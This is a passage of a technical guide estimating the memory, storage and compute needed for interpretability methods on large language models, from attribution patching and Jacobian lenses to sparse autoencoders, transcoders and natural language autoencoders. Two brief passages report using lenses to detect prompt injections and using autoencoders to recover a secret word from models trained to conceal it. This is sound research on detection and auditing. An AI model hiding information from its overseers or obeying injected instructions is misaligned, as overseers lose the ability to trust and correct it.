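Reading and steering activations requires only forward passes. Many other methods need gradients, which measure how much an output, such as the score of one answer, would change if an activation or weight changed slightly. A backward pass computes gradients for every layer in one sweep from the output back towards the input, and it needs many of the activations that inference software discards.

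### What the backward pass needs

A model with two layers, and with single numbers in place of vectors, shows why. One layer multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and squares the result, and the next multiplies that by a weight w₂:

a = w₁x, z = a², y = w₂z

With x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, the forward pass gives a = 6, z = 36 and y = 18. The backward pass starts at y and multiplies slopes on the way back:

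∂y/∂z = w₂ = 0.5

∂y/∂a = 0.5 × 2a = 6

∂y/∂x = 6 × w₁ = 18

These are gradients with respect to activations. The gradients with respect to weights come from the same sweep:

∂y/∂w₂ = z = 36

∂y/∂w₁ = 6 × x = 12

Computing the activation gradients requires the weights and a, because the slope of a square depends on the number being squared. Computing the weight gradients also requires z and x, the inputs to the two multiplications. The forward pass produces activations from the first layer to the last, and the backward pass uses them in reverse order, so the earliest ones must be stored longest. In an 80-layer model, the activations of layer 1 stay in memory until the backward pass has gone through the other 79 layers.

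According to Determined AI's *Activation Memory*, saved activations are the only part of the memory budget that can't be calculated from the number of parameters, because they grow with the length of the text and the number of texts processed together. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of a million tokens, they would take about 50 times as much memory as everything else in training combined.

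### How much it saves per layer

The standard estimate comes from Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*:

saved activations per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h) bytes

Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b is the number of sequences processed together, h is the width of the residual stream, and a is the number of attention heads.

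The 34 is the number of bytes per token per unit of width. Attention accounts for 11 of them: six for the queries, keys and values, two for the input they are computed from, two for the input to the last matrix, and one for a dropout mask. Dropout sets random values to zero during training, and the mask records which ones. The feed-forward network accounts for 19, mostly for the widened vectors before and after the non-linear function, and the two normalisation steps account for 4. The other term, 5as/h, covers the attention patterns. Each entry takes two bytes, its copy after dropout takes two more, and its dropout mask takes one.

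The formula assumes 16-bit numbers, dropout, a feed-forward network four times as wide as the residual stream, separate keys and values for every head, and the whole layer on one accelerator. It leaves out small items and the output layer.

For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B and one sequence of 2,048 tokens, s × b × h is 16.8 million and 5as/h is 80. Each layer then stores 1.9 GB of activations, and all 80 layers store 153 GB, which is more than the weights occupy. Without the attention patterns, the total falls to 46 GB.

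Llama 3.1 70B doesn't match all the formula's assumptions. It has no dropout, which accounts for three of the five bytes per attention entry, so its attention patterns take 43 GB instead of 107 GB. Its shared keys and values also take less memory. But its feed-forward network widens the vector twice in parallel and multiplies the results, which leaves more wide vectors to save. Counting item by item for this design gives 38.5 bytes instead of 34, or 52 GB without the patterns and 95 GB with them. The formula's estimate is therefore close for software that doesn't store the patterns, but far too high for software that does.

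Fast attention code avoids storing the full attention patterns for the backward pass too. It saves the queries and keys and recomputes the patterns from them block by block.

### Recomputing instead of storing

Gradient checkpointing extends the same idea to the whole layer. The software keeps only the residual stream at the start of each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software reruns the layer from its saved input, uses the recovered activations and then discards them. The saved inputs take 2 × s × b × h bytes per layer, or 2.7 GB for all 80 layers at 2,048 tokens. The layer being recomputed needs about another 0.6 GB of working space, without attention patterns.

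Recomputing the activations takes roughly one extra forward pass. In training, the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of its input and one for the gradient of its weights. An extra forward pass should therefore add a third to the total time. Korthikanti and colleagues measured an increase of 39% on a single layer of a model with 22 billion parameters, and 36% at 530 billion and a trillion. Recomputing only the attention patterns added 7% on the 22-billion-parameter model's layer.

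Attribution methods usually skip the weight gradients, so their backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass, and checkpointing adds closer to 50% to the total compute. For a few hundred prompts, the extra compute is worth it to cut memory from 52 GB to just over 3 GB.

Slicing every matrix across t accelerators cuts the memory each one needs for saved values by less than a factor of t, because each accelerator still keeps a full copy of the values between the sliced matrices. The count per layer falls from 34 to 10 + 24/t. With eight accelerators, each stores 17 GB for the example above, whereas an even split would take under 6 GB. The same paper's remedy is to divide the copied values by token, which brings the memory per accelerator down to that of an even split.

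With checkpointing, code at a hook point inside a recomputed layer runs twice, so a hook that records activations can record them twice, and a hook that adds random noise has to add the same noise both times.

### Gradients that nobody asked for

Most attribution methods need gradients only with respect to activations. The backward pass can discard each layer's gradients once it has moved to the preceding layer, unless the researcher wants to keep them. Keeping the gradient of the residual stream at every layer takes another 2.7 GB at 2,048 tokens.

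Each weight has its own gradient, so storing the weight gradients in 16 bits takes 141 GB for Llama 3.1 70B, whatever the length of the text. PyTorch treats the weights of a newly loaded model as trainable, so an ordinary backward pass computes all these gradients and leaves them in memory, even if the researcher only wanted to know which words mattered to the output.

Avoiding this takes two lines of code. One freezes the weights, and the other tells PyTorch to track gradients from a chosen activation onwards, usually the input token vectors. Without the second line, PyTorch stops with an error because nothing requires a gradient. Starting the tracking at layer 40 instead of the input halves the saved activations, because PyTorch then saves none for the earlier layers.

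*On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (Torroba-Hennigen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) notes that frozen weights still take part in the computation. In the small example, the activation gradients contain w₁ and w₂ but not x and z, so freezing the weights also avoids storing some activations. For Llama 3.1 70B, the count falls from 38.5 bytes to about 29.5.

| What the software keeps, Llama 3.1 70B | 20 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
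|---|---|---|---|
| General formula, with attention patterns | 0.46 GB | 153 GB | 1.9 TB |
| General formula, without patterns | 0.45 GB | 46 GB | 183 GB |
| Llama's own layers, without patterns | 0.50 GB | 52 GB | 207 GB |
| The same, weights frozen | 0.39 GB | 40 GB | 158 GB |
| The same, frozen and checkpointed | 0.03 GB | 3.2 GB | 13 GB |
| Extra if the weights are not frozen | 141 GB | 141 GB | 141 GB |

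Much interpretability work uses short prompts, so the column for 20 tokens is the most relevant to it. At that length, a backward pass adds less than half a gigabyte even without checkpointing, and the only serious risk of running out of memory comes from forgetting to freeze the weights.

With the weights loaded, a single B200 has about 12 GB free. At 2,048 tokens, that is enough for a checkpointed backward pass but not for an ordinary one. With unfrozen weights, the same job needs a second B200. The general formula omits the output scores, which can make a job run out of memory when little is free. In 32 bits, they take 1 GB for 2,048 tokens, but a researcher studying one answer can compute them at a single position, where they take half a megabyte.

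The difference is greater for Kimi K2. Checkpointing a 2,048-token text takes 1.8 GB, while 16-bit gradients for all the weights would take 2.08 TB, three and a half times the size of the released model.

Researchers who want gradients usually also have to use a slower library, because serving programs such as vLLM handle only forward passes and much of the fast code for 4-bit weights has no backward version.

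### Attribution patching

Activation patching takes a forward pass for every activation it replaces. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects of all the replacements together:

estimated effect = (h′ − h) · ∂L/∂h

Here h is an activation in the run under study, h′ is the same activation in the run for the other prompt, and L is the output of interest. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Memory has to hold the saved activations from one run and the activations being compared from the other. For a 20-token prompt on Llama 3.1 70B, the total is about 0.4 GB when the researcher compares the residual stream at all layers.

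Activation patching takes 1,600 runs to cover the same activations, which is feasible. Replacing each neuron, as researchers call an entry of the widened feed-forward vectors, would take 46 million runs. The gradient estimate takes three passes in both cases, so it becomes essential as the parts under study get smaller.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with no second prompt, in which h′ is zero and the score is the activation times its gradient. It computes this score for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 460,000 per token, and keeps those whose score exceeds 0.5% of the output to be explained. It repeats the analysis on Qwen3 32B, which takes about 65 GB in 16 bits, so one H200 can hold the model and the saved activations of a short prompt.

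The estimate is exact only if the output is linear in the activation. In the small example, the gradient at a = 6 is 6. Raising a to 8 increases y from 18 to 32, a change of 14, while the estimate is 12. Setting a to 0 changes y by −18, while the estimate is −36.

Softmax, the function that turns match scores into attention weights, can produce much worse errors. Suppose a head scores two tokens 10 and 0. The second token gets a weight of about 0.00005, and the slope of that weight with respect to the token's score is about the same. If a patch raises the second score to 20, the token's weight rises to almost 1, but the gradient estimate predicts about 0.001.

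Changing the backward pass can correct part of the error. Arora and colleagues use RelP, which leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats non-linear functions as fixed multipliers, blocks gradients through queries and keys, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. The halving prevents double counting. In the small example, a² is a multiplied by itself, so the halved gradient is 3, and 3 × 6 = 18 is exactly what y loses when a becomes 0. Blocking gradients through the queries and keys removes the misleading slopes of softmax, but the scores then don't show why a head attends where it does.

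A sensible procedure is to score every part with gradients and then actually patch the few hundred that score highest. This catches parts that the gradient overrates but misses those it underrates, such as the head above, because they never reach the shortlist. Patching a random sample of low-scoring parts would show how common these misses are.

A large model has few enough attention heads to patch each one directly. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120, so patching them one at a time takes 5,120 forward passes, which is practical on a short prompt with any machine that can run the model. The memory for a backward pass is most useful when the alternative is millions of forward passes.

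### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduce the straight-line error by taking the gradient at several points between a baseline and the actual input, and averaging:

attribution = (x − x₀) × average of ∂L/∂x at K points between x₀ and x

Here x₀ is the baseline, often a vector of zeros. In the small example, the average gradient along the path from a = 0 to a = 6 is 3, so the attribution is 6 × 3 = 18, which is again exact. For the attention head, moving the second score from 0 to 20 gives a predicted change of 0.13 with two steps and 1.00, the correct value, with twenty.

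When many inputs change together, the attributions still add up to the total change in the output if K is large enough, but an input's attribution can differ from the effect of changing that input alone.

Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, which Papernotes' *Jacobian Scopes*, a summary of research on gradient attribution, lists as a limitation. Memory use barely grows if the software handles one point at a time, because it needs only the saved activations of one run and a running total of the gradients. That total takes 67 MB in 32 bits for 2,048 input vectors. Running all 20 points together would be faster on short prompts but multiplies the saved activations by 20. For Llama 3.1 70B with frozen weights, that means 8 GB at 20 tokens and nearly 800 GB at 2,048 without checkpointing. The single-B200 setup for attribution patching therefore also works for integrated gradients,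 as long as the researcher can wait for 20 forward and 20 backward passes.

### The Jacobian lens

The methods described so far need the gradient of a single number. A Jacobian covers a whole vector of outputs. It has one row for each output, containing that output's gradient, and one backward pass computes only one row.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use Jacobians to correct the logit lens's readings of early layers. For each layer, they compute how a small change in that layer's residual stream would change the last layer's residual stream at the same token and all later ones. They average the result over token positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model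 more likely to use, now or later.

The finished lens is small, and reading with it takes only forward passes. It has one square matrix per layer, as wide as the residual stream. For Llama 3.1 70B, each matrix takes 134 MB in 16 bits, and all 80 take 10.7 GB. Someone who wants to watch for 1,000 particular words can multiply those words' rows of the output matrix by each layer's matrix in advance, and then needs 16 MB per layer.

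Fitting the lens takes 8,192 backward passes per prompt, one for each number in the final residual stream. Each pass gives one row of every layer's matrix. To speed this up, the software can process many copies of the prompt in a batch and compute a different row with each copy. Sixty-four copies of a 128-token prompt need as much memory as 8,192 tokens, which with frozen weights is 158 GB, or 13 GB with checkpointing. Eight copies need 20 GB without checkpointing, but the software then runs eight times as many batches. The running totals for the matrices take another 21 GB in 32 bits and can stay in the host's memory.

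The arithmetic is the larger burden. Fitting a lens to Llama 3.1 70B takes about 20 GPU-hours for 100 prompts of 128 tokens and 200 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts, including a forward pass for every copy. These figures assume 400 trillion operations per second, a reasonable rate for an H100.

Few people need to fit a lens themselves, because they can use one that someone else has fitted. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) provides lenses for 36 open models, up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* adds DeepSeek V4-Flash, which has about 280 billion parameters. It also includes a second lens for each model, which uses RelP's modified gradients.

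The largest example is *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, for a mixture-of-experts model from Thinking Machines with about 950 billion parameters. Its developer kept the weights in 4 bits and wrote code that expands them during both the forward and the backward pass. The fit covered the residual stream's 6,144 dimensions in 96 batches of 64 rows for each of 250 prompts. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the weights take about 534 GB, so one copy needs at least four B200s. This is good evidence that a single server can compute activation gradients for models of Kimi K2's size.

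The DeepSeek lens used 25 prompts. According to *J-Space* (2026), Anthropic reports that about 100 give a usable lens, and Neuronpedia used 616 for one small Gemma model. Sampling error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so it is about twice as large with 25 prompts as with 100.

Using more prompts doesn't remove the error that comes from replacing many layers with one matrix. A partial check is to change the activation along a lens direction and see whether the answer changes to match. *J-Space* describes a set of tests in which researchers swapped one concept for another inside Claude, such as France for China, and asked for a capital, a language or a continent. The answer changed to fit in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The directions affect what the model does, but a word's presence in the readout doesn't establish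 that the model is using it.

Averaging Jacobians also reduces memory use. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead computes them for individual inputs, on models up to a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B. This requires a separate 134 MB matrix for every input token, so 20 tokens take 2.7 GB and 2,048 tokens would take 275 GB.

### Influence functions

Influence functions trace behaviour back to training data. They estimate how the model's loss on some query, such as a harmful answer, would have changed if one training example had counted slightly more:

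influence = −∇L(query) · H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

Each ∇L is a gradient with respect to all the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how changing one weight alters the gradient with respect to another. This calculation needs the weight gradients, so freezing the weights to save memory isn't an option.

For Llama 3.1 70B, one gradient takes 141 GB and H would have 5 × 10²¹ entries, too many for any computer to store, so researchers approximate it. A common approximation uses two smaller matrices for each weight matrix. One records how the inputs to the weight matrix vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its output vary together. For all the weight matrices in Llama's 80 layers, these smaller matrices hold about 230 billion numbers, more than three times as many as the model itself, and take 0.9 TB in 32 bits. They can stay on disk,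 though, because the computation needs only one layer's matrices at a time, about 11.5 GB. Anthropic researchers used an approximation of this kind on models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023.

The software doesn't have to hold a full gradient either. It can use each layer's weight gradient as soon as the backward pass produces it and then free the space, so weight gradients take up at most 1.7 GB at a time. Torroba-Hennigen and colleagues describe a training method that updates the weights this way instead of accumulating gradients.

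Comparing a query with many examples is easier if the software compresses every gradient first. The same paper, which is about training, explains how to do this without a giant projection matrix. An arbitrary linear map that compresses the gradient of one 8,192 by 28,672 matrix to 4,096 numbers would take up 1.9 TB. Multiplying the gradient by a thin matrix on each side also leaves 4,096 numbers, in a 64 by 64 block, but the two thin matrices take up only 4.7 MB. With seven weight matrices in each of 80 layers, a compressed gradient for the whole model is then 4.6 MB, and a million of them fill 4.6 TB of disk. Compression distorts the comparison somewhat, and it is hard to judge by how much without the full gradients.

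The number of passes is harder to reduce. Every training example needs its own forward and backward pass, so scoring the full training set once takes about as much computation as the original training run. In practice, researchers first select candidates with a faster method, such as text search, and score only those. Llama 3.1 70B and Kimi K2 have open weights, but their developers have not published the training data, so outsiders can score only texts they suspect were in it.

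## How large are the extra models that interpretability trains?

Activations and gradients come directly from the model under study. Many researchers now also train a second model on the activations to turn them into something a person can read. Some of these second models are small enough to ignore. Others have more parameters than the original model, and the activations needed to train them can fill thousands of disks.

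### Sparse autoencoders

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers per token, but it seems to represent many more concepts than that, each as a direction, with only a few present at once. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of such directions, or features, and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it with two equations:

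f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f lists the strength of every feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. In this version, the function σ sets a feature's strength to zero if it is below that feature's own threshold. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty for the number of active features. The released dictionaries were trained with a target of between 10 and 150 active features per activation.

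Nearly all the parameters are in the two matrices:

parameters ≈ 2 × width × features

For one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, a dictionary of 65,536 features has 1.07 billion parameters and takes 2.1 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A dictionary of a million features has 17 billion parameters and takes 34 GB. Even at the smaller size, separate dictionaries for all 80 layers have 86 billion parameters in total, more than the model itself.

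Training takes several times as much memory, because each parameter also needs a gradient and optimizer state, the extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, count 12 bytes per parameter in total. At that rate, the small dictionary needs 13 GB and the large one 206 GB. The feature strengths also use memory, because the software has to compute all of them to determine which are active. For a million features and a batch of 4,096 tokens, they take up 8.6 GB.

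A finished dictionary takes far less memory if the researcher only wants a few features. When each feature has its own threshold, the software can compute a single feature from one row of W_enc, which is 16 KB for Llama 3.1 70B. Steering with that feature takes one column of W_dec, another 16 KB. Some dictionaries keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, so the software has to compute every feature to tell whether a given one is active.

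Ordinary dictionary training uses only stored activations, so the model doesn't have to be in memory. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few dictionaries "end to end", replacing the activation with its reconstruction and training the dictionary to preserve the model's predictions. This requires having the whole model in memory and running a backward pass from the output to the dictionary's layer.

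### Activation datasets

According to Goodfire, tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful sparse autoencoder on a small model, but training one on a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking takes billions. The company saved the residual stream at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens. At 7,168 numbers per token and two bytes per number, this comes to 43 TB, or about 33 TB after compression. The text would take 12 GB, at four bytes per token.

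Ten eight-GPU machines would need six hours at 14,000 tokens per second each. Goodfire prepared the model's responses in advance, so the harvest only had to process finished text, which is much faster than generating it.

Writing to disk is the most demanding step, since ten machines together write 2 GB per second for six hours. To save all 61 layers, each machine would have to write 12 GB per second, and the total would reach 2.6 petabytes. The link from the accelerators to the host could still carry that, but few disks could write that fast.

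Training then has to read all of this data back. Reading 33 TB once at 1 GB per second takes nine hours, and the accelerators sit idle whenever the storage can't supply data fast enough. Training also works better on tokens in random order, because neighbouring tokens in a document resemble each other, but random reads are slower than sequential ones.

Researchers can avoid storing activations by computing them during dictionary training and discarding them after use. The model and the dictionary then have to share the accelerators, and the activations have to be computed again for every new dictionary, which takes about 480 GPU-hours for Kimi K2 Thinking. If the activations are stored, researchers can compute them on a large machine and train the dictionary on a smaller one. Training a million-feature dictionary for one layer of Kimi K2 takes 180 GB of memory, less than a third of the size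 of Kimi K2.6's released weights.

Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on its data and used the features to steer Kimi K2 Thinking in the middle of its reasoning. Goodfire's post shows examples of features but gives no measure of how well they reconstruct the activations.

A full set of dictionaries takes much more data. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, over 3,000 times the size of Goodfire's dataset, to produce Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total.

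### Cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for a feed-forward network. It computes which features are active from the network's input and uses them to approximate the network's output. It has the same two matrices as a sparse autoencoder, so it is the same size.

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept often appears as a different feature in several layers, which clutters any attempt to trace a computation. A cross-layer transcoder solves this by letting a feature contribute to the outputs of later layers as well. Every feature still reads from one layer, but it needs a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. For a model with L layers:

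parameters ≈ width × features per layer × (L + L(L + 1)/2)

For a model with L layers, there are L encoders, one per layer, and L(L + 1)/2 decoders, one for each pair of a source layer and a target layer that is the same or later. The total therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, a width of 2,048 and about 1.2 billion parameters. With 65,536 features per layer, the formula gives the transcoder 152 × 2,048 × 65,536 parameters, or 20.4 billion, about sixteen times as many as the model.

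The equations in their paper let features write only to later layers, not to their own, which would reduce the total to 18.3 billion. Taken literally, however, this leaves the first layer's output with no features to reproduce it. McDougall and colleagues describe a closely related design in which features write to their own layer as well, so 20.4 billion is the more plausible count. (The 27.4 billion that Draye and colleagues mention is for a dictionary half as large again.)

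At 12 bytes per parameter, training takes 245 GB, about three times what a single H100 holds. Draye and colleagues use feature sharding, in which each of eight GPUs holds an eighth of the features, with their encoder and decoder vectors. That takes about 31 GB per GPU by the same count. The more usual method gives each GPU a full copy of the model and different data, which doesn't help when one copy is too large for one GPU. With feature sharding, all the GPUs receive the same activations. Each computes its own features and their contributions to every layer's output, and the GPUs add these contributions together. Each GPU then compares the sum with the true output and updates only its own features.

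This also reduces traffic between the GPUs. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, they exchange contributions to 16 layers, which total 268 million numbers. If every GPU held a full copy, they would have to exchange gradients for all 20.4 billion parameters.

Training took 17.5 hours on eight 80 GB H100s and used about 300 million tokens. The trained model reproduces 75% of the variance in the feed-forward outputs with an average of 22.5 active features, which is similar to what others have reported for such models.

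The activations took far more space than the transcoder. Draye and colleagues stored each number in 8 bits and then compressed the files, which reduced the activations from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. The 8-bit format introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%. For planning, 4 TB looks optimistic, because training needs both the inputs and the outputs of 16 feed-forward networks. At 16 bits, these take 39 TB for 300 million tokens, which the team's best compression ratio of 3.6 would reduce to 11 TB.

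A cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.1 70B with the same 65,536 features per layer would have 1.8 trillion parameters. The weights alone would take 3.6 TB in 16 bits, and training would take 21 TB, the entire memory of about 270 H100s. Separate transcoders for each layer would have 86 billion parameters in total. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. It trained a smaller alternative for all five models, covering four layers spread through each model.

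### Attribution graphs

The purpose of a cross-layer transcoder is usually to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. The software runs the model on a prompt, records the active features, and treats the attention patterns and other non-linear steps as fixed. What remains between two features is linear:

strength of link = decoder vector of the earlier feature × J × encoder vector of the later one

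J is the Jacobian from the output of the earlier feed-forward network to the input of the later one. A single backward pass from the later feature's encoder vector computes that vector's product with J for all earlier layers and tokens, so the software never has to store J. Dot products with the earlier features' decoder vectors then give all the links into the later feature.

Draye and colleagues give no memory figure for this step, but the earlier numbers allow an estimate. If a prompt has 20 tokens and 22.5 features are active per token in each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, there are 7,200 active features. Each needs one backward pass, and the software can run these passes in batches. The table of links takes 0.2 GB at 32 bits per entry.

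Most of the transcoder can stay in the host's memory. The software needs the encoders to find the active features, but it can load them one layer at a time, at 0.27 GB per layer. It then needs decoder vectors only for the active features, which take another 0.25 GB, compared with 37 GB for the complete decoders. A consumer GPU can therefore compute attribution graphs with a transcoder that took eight H100s to train. For Llama 3.1 70B with the same number of active features per layer, the decoder vectors and the links would take about 29 GB on top of the weights, so the obstacle for that model is training the transcoder.

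The graphs don't show why a head attended to one word and not another, because the attention patterns are fixed. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears only as error terms. In a GPT-2 example, the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is" has a replacement score of 0.77, which means about three quarters of the influence on the answer ran through features and the rest through error terms.

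### Lenses for every part of a large model

A trained lens corrects the logit lens by passing the activation through a learned map before the model's final steps:

scores = W_U × norm(M h + b)

Here h is the activation, M and b are the learned map, and W_U is the model's own output matrix. M is a square matrix with one row and one column for each number in the activation, so a lens for Llama 3.1 70B has 67 million parameters. Training one lens per layer is practical, at 5.4 billion parameters in total.

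Pettyjohn and colleagues wanted to read six places in each layer, including the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network, plus two at the ends of the model. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so reading all these places requires 758 lenses of 268 million parameters each. Together, the lenses have 203 billion parameters, half as many as the model itself.

The OmniLens software shrinks each lens by restricting it to the form M = I + BA. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. B has only 64 columns and A only 64 rows, so their product can change the activation along at most 64 directions. For the 70B model, this cuts each lens by 98.4%, to 1.06 million parameters. Together, the 482 lenses then have 509 million parameters instead of 32 billion, and their training state falls from 388 GB to 6.1 GB.

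At the last layer of GPT-2, a lens trained with only 64 directions matches the model's final predictions almost as well as a full lens. Training a full lens and then cutting it down to 64 directions works much worse. The full lens changes the activation in many ways that make little difference to the prediction, and a lens trained with only 64 directions learns to leave those changes out.

The 388 GB rules out full lenses only because OmniLens keeps a complete copy of the lenses and their training state on every accelerator. Splitting that memory across the experiment's 96 accelerators would put 4 GB on each. Low-rank lenses are still the better choice because they also reduce computation, but full lenses would be feasible if the software were rewritten.

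OmniLens also reduces memory by using only part of the vocabulary. Training compares the lens's distribution over next tokens with the model's, which normally takes a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. OmniLens can instead compare only the model's most likely tokens, or these plus a random sample of the rest, weighted so that the result is correct on average. The table gives the results on GPT-2, and its last three columns show the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's, which is zero for a perfect match.

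| Tokens compared at each position | Peak memory | Last layer | All layers, mean | First four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,257 | 16.3 GB | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 |
| 256 most likely | 4.7 GB | 0.054 | 1.053 | 1.893 |
| 256 most likely and 256 sampled | 8.2 GB | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 |

The option that uses the least memory cuts usage by 71% and barely affects the last layer, but it nearly doubles the error in the first four layers, where a trained lens is most useful. Sampling recovers most of the lost accuracy with half the original memory.

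A careless implementation can lose the whole saving. Each position needs different rows of the output matrix, and copying those rows for 8,192 positions, with 512 tokens per position and a width of 4,096, creates a temporary array of 69 GB. Pettyjohn and colleagues wrote code that computes each score without the copy, which cut peak memory for that step to 0.15 GB.

Training the 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B took about 1,440 GPU-hours on 96 A100 GPUs with 40 GB each. Peak memory per GPU was 34.7 GB with the sampled vocabulary and 35.5 GB with the full one, so sampling made little difference at this size. It matters for longer texts, since on an 8-billion-parameter model, one such GPU could train on texts of 4,096 tokens only with a sampled vocabulary.

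Storing 482 activations for each of 2,048 tokens takes 16 GB of the 34.7 GB, and each GPU's share of the model's weights takes only 1.5 GB, so most of the memory is unrelated to the lenses' parameters. Eight 80 GB GPUs could run the same job, because each would hold 18 GB of weights instead of 1.5 GB and use about 51 GB in total. Training would take days instead of 15 hours.

The run on Llama 3.1 405B was much smaller. It used the same 96 GPUs but only 126 lenses, one per layer, with texts of 256 tokens and the 256 most likely tokens at each position. It lasted eight training steps of about five and a half minutes each and peaked at 37.1 GB per GPU. Pettyjohn and colleagues present it as a demonstration that the software works at this size and do not claim that the lenses are useful.

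Whether lenses are worth training depends on the task. Pettyjohn and colleagues used trained lenses to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model. On the 70B model, across ten tasks, the trained lenses ranked an attacked prompt above a clean one 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the logit lens, which needs no training. On the 8B model, the logit lens did better, with 92.0% against 89.3%. Their work on toxic language in the 8B model is a stronger argument for covering the whole model, because the places where toxicity was most visible tended to be poor places to intervene.

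### Models that describe activations in words

Explainer models describe an activation in ordinary language, which avoids having to work out what each feature in a dictionary means. They usually start as copies of the model under study, so they are about the same size.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into it. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) uses a published oracle for Gemma 2 9B that consists of a low-rank adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model. The same copy of Gemma can produce the activations with the adapter off and explain them with it on, so the extra memory is little more than the adapter.

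Natural language autoencoders take more memory. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. A verbalizer describes an activation in text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The closer the reconstructed activation is to the original, the better the description must have been. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions are uninformative at first and improve along with the reconstruction.

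The verbalizer is a full copy of the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the reconstructor as a copy cut off after the layer under study. The reconstructor receives the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a training recipe for layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The verbalizer and the reconstructor first learn from examples. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Together, the two parts have about 13 billion parameters. Updating all of them during training takes 160 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, ten times what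 Qwen3-8B needs to run.

Reading activations requires only the verbalizer. A researcher can save the activations, unload the original model and then load the verbalizer, so peak memory use is the size of one model. Reading activations while the original model runs requires holding both models in memory at once, which takes 282 GB for Llama 3.1 70B.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description explains anything. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection that an explainer can succeed by guessing the model's input text and restating it. This worry is reasonable because training begins with examples that pair activations with summaries of the preceding text.

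The same paper notes that an auditor will often receive a fine-tuned copy of a model, and that training a new verbalizer for each copy would take more resources than the audit. Retraining may be unnecessary, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an existing autoencoder also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model tested.

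*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reuses one published autoencoder, made for Qwen2.5-7B, on other models. Small trained adapters translate those models' activations into Qwen's. A classifier identifying behaviour from the autoencoder's descriptions alone was right 95.3% of the time on Qwen's own activations, 88.2–94.4% on the models the method started from, and 84.9% on OLMo. If this holds for larger models, a small verbalizer could describe the activations of a model many times its size, though it might miss anything the small model cannot represent.

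### Comparing two models

To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers can train one dictionary on the activations of both the original and fine-tuned models. This dictionary, called a crosscoder, has an encoder and a decoder vector for each feature in each model. If a feature matters in only one model, fine-tuning may have added or removed it. With two models, a crosscoder is twice as large as an ordinary dictionary and needs twice as much stored data, but researchers can load the models one at a time as long as both process the same text.

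A natural language autoencoder can do something similar without a new dictionary, by describing the difference between the two models' activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* tested this on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word for most of the models.

The table gives the sizes of these extra models for Llama 3.1 70B, whose own weights take 141 GB. Dictionaries have 65,536 features per layer unless the row gives another number, and the natural language autoencoder is for layer 53, two thirds of the way through the model. The training column assumes 12 bytes per parameter and leaves out activations.

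| Extra model | Parameters | Weights, 16-bit | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank lenses, 482 places | 0.5 billion | 1 GB | 6 GB |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 1.1 billion | 2.1 GB | 13 GB |
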